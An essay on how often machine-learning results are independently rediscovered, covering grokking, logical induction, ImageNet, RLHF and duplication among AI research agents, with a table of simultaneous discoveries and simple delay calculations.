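Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and others at OpenAI described it at a workshop in 2021 and in a preprint in January 2022. They trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, and the network is trained on only some of them.

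In one experiment on division, the network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but showed little progress on the other entries until about 100,000 steps. It took nearly a million steps to get almost all of those right as well.

A simplified calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose a network can fit the training entries either by memorising them or by learning the rule, and that training includes a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared parameters. If memorising requires a sum of 100 and the rule requires 40, the penalties are 1 and 0.4. The network memorises first because that is quicker. Once the error on the training entries is near zero, further training mostly reduces the penalty, so the network gradually moves towards the rule.

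Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two of the researchers, reportedly made the discovery by accident when they left some experiments running for days instead of hours. An accidental discovery is weaker evidence of a singleton when many people could have the same accident, even if nobody was deliberately pursuing the result. If 200 researchers a year ran suitable experiments, and each had a 1% chance of leaving one on long enough and noticing the result, the chance of at least one discovery in a year would be 87%.

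Others had already seen parts of the pattern. Around 1990, physicists calculated that some simple networks jump to perfect generalisation as they get more examples, rather than as they train for longer. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and others showed that double descent can also happen over the course of training. This is the closest earlier result because it also involves a late improvement, but it lacks the long plateau and the leap from almost no generalisation to almost perfect accuracy.

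No independent report of the full effect is known, but grokking is a weak candidate for a singleton. The experiments needed only a small network and a single GPU, and by 2021 interpretability researchers had begun training tiny transformers to study them. Someone else would probably have found the effect within a year or two if the OpenAI group had not. This estimate can't be checked, because the paper became well known and later researchers were already looking for grokking.

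### Logical induction

A research problem may have no duplicates because few people think it is worth stating. One candidate from alignment research is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. It addresses how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Under ordinary probability theory, anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem that follows from them.

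Garrabrant's group treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the market charges 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digit is too far along to compute in time. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares gains 20 cents on each, on average, and about $200 on 1,000 of them. If the price stayed at 30 cents, the market's losses would grow without limit, so prices must settle at about 10 cents to satisfy the criterion.

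The group also proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. The algorithm simulates more and more traders, and each day sets prices at which their combined strategy cannot profit. It is far too slow to use, but its existence surprised at least one participant in the online discussion, who had expected self-referential statements to make it impossible. An example is a statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise the share is worth nothing, so it seems that traders could profit at any price. The algorithm avoids this problem because traders' orders must change smoothly with the price, which prevents them from exploiting tiny differences around 50 cents.

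The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote about the problem in 1967, so it is not a singleton, but the criterion may be one. The closest things to it were earlier attempts from the same institute and its associates, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's work on basing probability theory on betting games. The surprised participant judged that nobody else had been close. This is the opinion of an admirer rather than a rival, but there were very few rivals who could have been asked.

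Later unpublished work produced a weaker criterion, under which a trader has to actually make unlimited money, not just hold bets that could pay off without limit. The two versions agree for any market that a computer can run. People who knew the original could find variations, but there is no sign that anyone reached the original independently.

Without Garrabrant's group, the logical induction criterion might have taken many years to appear, and perhaps nobody would have tried to develop it. It is reasonable to call it a probable singleton, though as much because few people were working on the problem as because the problem is hard. Few later results depend on the criterion, so a long delay might have had little effect.

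### ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is a different kind of candidate because the idea was simple but hard to carry out. Fei-Fei Li and others presented it in 2009 with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and later expanded it to more than 14 million images. They collected the images from the web and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them.

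In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the network now called AlexNet on 1.2 million ImageNet images. Its error rate in that year's ImageNet competition was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next-best entry, and this result led much of the field to adopt deep networks.

Neither of the two datasets closest to ImageNet could have taken its place in 2012. Tiny Images (2008) had about 80 million pictures, but they were only 32 pixels wide and nobody had checked most of the labels. PASCAL had careful labels, but for only 20 kinds of object. Microsoft's COCO followed in 2014 with about 328,000 images, but ImageNet had already shown the value of such collections, so COCO doesn't show what would have happened without ImageNet.

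ImageNet does not clearly pass the money test. Mechanical Turk, which had opened in 2005, made the labelling affordable for a university group, and many better-funded organisations could have paid for it. They were not convinced that so much data would be worth the trouble. By the argument about Lorenz, this cheap new source of labour also makes it likely that someone else would soon have built a large collection.

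Without ImageNet, a comparable collection might have taken another two to five years to appear. The revival of neural networks would probably have been delayed by less, because networks trained on graphics chips had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 and were improving speech recognition. Both estimates are very uncertain. A resource of this kind is especially likely to pre-empt duplicates, since anyone who wants millions of labelled photographs can download them and has no reason to collect them again. The lack of a duplicate is therefore almost no evidence that ImageNet was a singleton.

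## Which kinds of contribution are duplicated within months

ImageNet and logical induction have no known duplicates, while two groups published sparse attention methods within two days of each other. The kind of contribution may explain part of the difference.

Most known duplicates are of four kinds: a known technique applied to a new model or task, a fix for a bottleneck that many groups have run into, a formula derived from the same mathematics, and a regularity measured once researchers can run large enough experiments. The remaining cases are accidental findings, new problem statements and costly resources. Sorting them takes some judgement. Sparse autoencoders, for example, were a known technique applied to language models, but they also offered a way around a common bottleneck.

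| Kind | Case | Gap | Common precursor | Evidence for independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known technique moved | Image captioning, 2014 | Same day (Google, Stanford); a month (Baidu, Google) | Translation and image networks | Good for Google and Stanford, unclear for Baidu and Google |
| Known technique moved | Sparse autoencoders, 2023 | 3 weeks, or 3 months from the first posts | *Toy Models of Superposition*, Conjecture's interim report | Moderate; the teams read each other's drafts |
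| Known technique moved | Activation steering, 2023 | 1 month | Arithmetic on word and image vectors | Fairly good |
| Known technique moved | Task and function vectors, 2023 | Same month | Research on in-context learning | Fairly good |
| Known technique moved | R1 and Kimi k1.5, 2025 | Same day | OpenAI's o1 | Strong |
| Known technique moved | Directions for misalignment, 2025 | Same month | Betley's finding and test questions | Fairly good |
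| Known technique moved | On-policy self-distillation, 2026 | Probably under 2 months | Better-informed teachers | Weak |
| Shared bottleneck | Training hidden layers, 1985–86 | About a year | *Perceptrons*, the Widrow-Hoff rule | Fairly good |
| Shared bottleneck | Soft attention, 2014 | 1 to 2 months | Graves's handwriting network | Unclear |
| Shared bottleneck | Exact attention in less memory, 2021–22 | 5 months | One-pass softmax | Unclear |
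| Shared bottleneck | Position interpolation, 2023 | Same month | LLaMA, rotary encoding | Good |
| Shared bottleneck | Speculative decoding, 2022–23 | 2 months | Blockwise parallel decoding | Good |
| Shared bottleneck | Sparse attention, 2025 | 2 days | *Quest* | Strong |
| Shared bottleneck | Inoculation prompting, 2025 | Same day, by agreement | Betley's paper | Strong |
| Common derivation | Variational autoencoder, 2013–14 | Under 7 weeks | Variational inference on large datasets | Strong |
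| Common derivation | Concrete and Gumbel-softmax, 2016 | Same month | Reparameterization and Gumbel-max tricks | Good |
| Common derivation | Flow matching, 2022 | About a month | Continuous normalizing flows | Fairly good |
| Common derivation | Reverse-mode differentiation, 1960–89 | Years to decades | The chain rule | Good for most pairs |
| Common derivation | Diffusion and score-based models, 2015 and 2019 | 4 years | None clear | Fairly good |
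| Common derivation | Fast weights and linear attention, 1991 and 2020 | 29 years | None clear | Fairly good |
| Measured regularity | Search at answering time, 2024 | 5 days | Verifiers, voting among answers | Strong |
| Measured regularity | Joint effect of data and model size, 2019–20 | 4 months | Baidu's scaling study | Moderate |
| Measured regularity | Error as a power law in data, 1993 and 2017 | 24 years | A theory paper of 1992 | Fairly good |
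| Measured regularity | Double descent, 1989 and 2017–18 | 28 years; 2 months between two later papers | Networks with more parameters than examples | Weak for the later papers |
| Accidental finding | Emergent misalignment, 2025 | No full duplicate known | | |
| Accidental finding | Grokking, 2021 | No full duplicate known | | |
| New problem | Logical induction, 2016 | No duplicate known | | |
| New problem | Singular learning theory, from the late 1990s | No duplicate known | | |
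| Costly resource | ImageNet, 2009 | No duplicate known | | |

In all seven cases where a known technique was applied to a new setting, two groups did so within about three months of each other. In six of the seven cases where two groups fixed the same bottleneck, the fixes came within five months of each other. Of the six cases where two groups derived the same mathematics, three were duplicated within months, and in those three the groups wanted the same formula for the same kind of model at the same time. Fast weights and linear attention share most of their algebra, but transformers did not exist in 1991, so nobody needed a more efficient one. Duplication within months therefore seems to depend less on shared mathematics than on groups needing the same result at the same time.

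These are small numbers. Even if the seven techniques were a random sample, a true rate of 65% would produce seven short gaps about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The rows are also not all independent, since DeepSeek and Moonshot account for two of them and Betley's work was the precursor of two more. Accidental findings and new problems have only two cases each, and costly resources have one.

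### Selection, shared precursors and loose definitions

The table can't show how often each kind of contribution gets duplicated, because people remember striking duplicates, such as two rival companies publishing in the same week. Researchers apply known techniques to new models all the time, and for most of those papers nobody has looked for a duplicate.

Pre-emption also makes the gaps between known duplicates shorter. Suppose 100 results each have one rival group, and the rivals would finish at times spread evenly over the next five years. If publication stops every rival who is more than three months from finishing, five duplicates appear, all within three months, and the other 95 are never recorded. Almost every gap in the table is either under six months or at least four years, as one would expect if rivals either had nearly finished or never heard of the earlier work. Short gaps among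 known duplicates are therefore poor evidence that a typical result would have had a second discoverer within months.

The objection about shared precursors, which people raised over the captioning papers, applies to every case with a gap of under a year. The next step after a precursor sometimes took only about four months, as it did from LLaMA to position interpolation, from the preview of o1 to R1 and Kimi k1.5, and from Betley's paper to the directions for misalignment. Short gaps therefore occur only after a precursor is public, and only when there is demand for the next step. Blockwise parallel decoding was public for four years before anyone published speculative decoding.

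A looser definition of a duplicate would produce more of them. For instance, all four versions of activation steering from 2023 could count instead of one pair. A stricter definition is a better test of whether the short gaps come from loose matching. If both groups must have essentially the same formula or procedure, the clearest recent cases are the variational autoencoder, Gumbel-softmax, flow matching, position interpolation, speculative decoding and inoculation prompting. Their gaps are all about two months or less, so loose matching does not explain them. But fast weights and linear attention nearly meet the stricter definition too, and they appeared 29 years apart.

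### Rates in other sciences

Researchers have measured duplication rates more carefully in other sciences. Clancy reviews their estimates in *How common is independent discovery?* and concludes that about 2 to 3% of projects are duplicated, at least for academic papers.

The oldest estimate comes from Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. In it, 1.2% said that someone had anticipated their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, the chance over a whole project is about twice that. The chances add up over a career, and 63% had been anticipated at least once.

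Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has better data on duplicated discoveries. Researchers deposit each finished structure in a shared database, which usually keeps it confidential until publication, so a team that narrowly loses a race still leaves a record. Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discoverer. Their method misses teams that gave up before finishing.

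Other measures of duplication vary more. Painter and others found that 5.6% of new technical terms in evolutionary medicine were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is too high because some of the papers may share authors. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents.

Clancy's main caveat is that important ideas may be duplicated more often. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer got 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He concludes that an idea probably has backup discoverers if people can see in advance that it will matter, and that ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are more likely to depend on a single discoverer.

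In machine learning, contributions tend to be duplicated sooner when many people can already see that they would be valuable. Anyone running a large transformer in 2022 could see the value of faster generation. Few people in 2015 saw the potential of diffusion models, and the second version came four years later.

### Counts for machine learning

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched for simultaneous discoveries among 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025.

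1. A program followed random paths through the citations between these papers and learned a "future vector" for each one, which represents the later work that grew out of it.
2. It listed pairs from the same year whose future vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. There were 483,809 pairs.
3. It dropped pairs with an author in common, then those in which either paper had fewer than three citations from other ICLR papers. Only 334 pairs remained.
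4. It dropped pairs in which either paper had no clear topic, leaving 162. In only four of these did both papers have the same topic.

Huang concluded that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics. One explanation he offers is that preprints spread so quickly that the second group cites the first.

The comparison with physics is doubtful because the two studies define simultaneous discovery in nearly opposite ways. The method came from Kim, Kojaku and Ahn's *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). They checked 80 highly cited candidates and classed 34 as independent simultaneous discoveries because the researchers explicitly referred to the rival work. Another 30 were groups of papers by the same authors. Huang's validation check instead requires that neither paper cite the other. Concrete and Gumbel-softmax would fail it because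 Jang's group cited Maddison's. Most acknowledged concurrent work would fail it too.

The check also accepts pairs that aren't duplicates. The one same-topic pair that Huang reports as confirmed is a paper on the lengths that matter when a robot fits objects together and a benchmark for safe manipulation with robot hands. Neither could replace the other. The count of four pairs in nine years therefore can't be used to estimate how often machine-learning results are duplicated.

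*IdeaTaste*, a study of research proposals by Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), offers a different kind of baseline. It used a language model to summarise the abstracts of papers from 2026 in five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model then compared each paper with the five most similar ones from the same year. In the four areas studied, which included machine learning systems and code generation, 11% to 14% of a paper's parts had a match, with rarely matched parts given more weight. This measures partial overlap rather than duplication, because a paper can share its problem with one similar paper and its motivation with another without repeating either.

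Counting the notes in which authors acknowledge concurrent work would be more direct, but such counts are hard to find and may not exist.

### How much sooner the first result arrives

The gap between a result and its duplicate is a direct estimate of how much time the first group saved (under seven weeks for the variational autoencoder). If nobody duplicated the result, one has to estimate the chance that somebody else would have found it.

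Suppose this chance is p in every period, and let E be the expected number of periods until someone succeeds. One period always passes. With probability 1 − p nobody succeeds in it, and the wait starts again. So

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p

| Chance of someone else finding it | Expected delay | Chance that nobody has after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a month | 10 months | Practically zero |
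| 10% a year | 10 years | 12% |
| 2.5% a year | 40 years | 60% |

Saving ten months on a result is useful, but much less useful than saving forty years. The last row uses the typical rate from Clancy's survey and assumes that a project takes a year. If projects take two years, the yearly chance is lower and the delay is longer. The 10% a year is Clancy's illustrative figure for an important paper.

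A single duplicate gives only a rough estimate of how often rivals arrive. A gap of two months fits an average of one rival every two months, but at the 5% level it is also compatible with an average of about three weeks or of more than three years. Selection makes the estimate worse, because if the gap had been longer, the first paper would have pre-empted the second and no duplicate would have appeared.

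The chance of duplication is often not constant. It can jump when a precursor appears. If it is 2.5% a year for ten years and then rises to 10% a month, the expected delay is about 9.6 years, rather than the forty years expected at a constant 2.5%. Something like this probably happened with linear attention. The chance can also start high and then fall, because some rivals have nearly finished when the first result appears while others are not working on the problem.

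Ideas also differ in how likely someone else is to find them, so averaging over them is misleading. Suppose one idea in ten has a 20% chance of being found each year and the others have about a 0.56% chance. The average is still 2.5%, but after 20 years 81% of the ideas would remain undiscovered, compared with 60% if every idea had the average chance. A low average rate can therefore include a few ideas that someone else would have found almost at once and many that would have stayed unknown for generations.

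Wars offer a partial test because they interrupt the news that normally stops people from repeating each other's work. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists on opposing sides largely lost access to each other's journals. The titles of their papers grew less alike each year, which suggests that the two sides were not simply making the same discoveries separately. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years. It turned out that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But renewed contact did not clearly improve American mathematics as a whole, perhaps because the most important Soviet results had already reached the United States or had American duplicates.

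### Would others have developed training from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards techniques for harder alignment problems. Critics later argued that RLHF had made chatbots more profitable and so sped up the arrival of dangerous AI.

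Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, argued that RLHF was not very important commercially at first, and that as it became more important, it was "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". On this view, his team sped up RLHF mainly in years when it made little money, which gave alignment researchers an early start on the problems it does not solve, with little benefit to companies.

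The pattern in the table gives him some support. Applying RLHF to language models meant moving a known technique to a new kind of model, and after GPT-3 came out in 2020, it was obvious that language models were bad at following instructions. But the pattern applies only once the precursors exist. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few rivals were likely to start then.

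One critic replied that, between GPT-3 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which had largely the same people. The delay calculation gives this some support. If the chance of someone acting were a constant 10% a month, the chance that nobody would act in those 29 months would be only about 5%. But OpenAI had been publishing its work on RLHF for language models since 2019, so other laboratories had less reason to invent it and could wait until they needed it.

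The critic's claim also leaves out DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Sparrow is weak evidence of independent discovery, because DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with Christiano. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done this work or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had argued against the work.

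They also disagreed about whether anything else could have replaced RLHF. Christiano thought ordinary training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and which an outsider guessed had been trained without RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

A different critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. The reply is sound, but it applies to harms as well as benefits, so his case depends on having RLHF earlier being worth more to alignment research than to companies.

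Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while his first critic's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Neither estimate isolates the effect of RLHF. Christiano is probably right that someone would have applied RLHF to chatbots soon after it became commercially valuable, but the history can't confirm this because the early RLHF teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had ties to the original work.

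### Duplication by AI researchers

AI systems that propose or carry out research could change how often duplicates occur. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 short ideas on a topic and found only about 200 distinct ones. Expert reviewers still rated its best ideas as more novel than those of human experts. The two findings are compatible because a novelty score for one idea can't show that a thousand others follow the same template, as the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains.

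Some research that appears new is copied. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. The models may have seen the originals in training, so these are not rediscoveries in the usual sense.

Larger studies from 2026 compare AI proposals with human papers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five language models and five systems for prompting them. They turned each idea into a vector and measured the average distance between ideas in the same area. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers, although the prompts asked for novelty. Even ideas from different models were closer together than human papers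 were. The gap was largest, about 11%, for GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model they tested. A smaller average distance does not prove that there are more duplicates, because the number of duplicates depends on the few closest pairs.

Zhong and colleagues measured overlap more directly, using more than 90,000 proposals from six models. When agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were told only which field they were working in, 81% to 87% of the parts of a proposal also appeared in similar proposals from the same model, compared with 12% to 16% for human papers. Giving each agent a topic and letting it read earlier proposals reduced the repetition to between 37% and 48%. Several of the six models, including Flash-Lite, were small, fast versions, so the strongest systems may repeat less.

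The AI proposals rarely anticipated what people later published. They covered the ideas in human papers from 2026 only about 18% as well as other human papers did, and they matched the papers' problems and motivations more often than their concrete approaches. So far, these systems seem much more likely to duplicate one another than to duplicate human researchers.

Repetition also occurs when AI agents run experiments. *Agora* (2026) describes many agents that work on one task and share a record of their results. Different accounts posted identical scores in 523 pairs of contributions, and in 76% of these pairs the two contributions came within an hour of each other. *Agora* does not call them independent rediscoveries, because agents may have rerun the same earlier experiment or reached the same score by different methods.

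In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% accuracy on their task. A single laboratory had reached 78.2% with 40 papers, at about a third of the cost. In exchange for the redundancy, the parallel laboratories passed their milestones sooner.

Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence that an idea was ready for discovery than agreement between human groups. Copies of one model share nearly all their training and read the same papers, so a thousand of them reaching the same idea may be only slightly stronger evidence than one copy reaching it.
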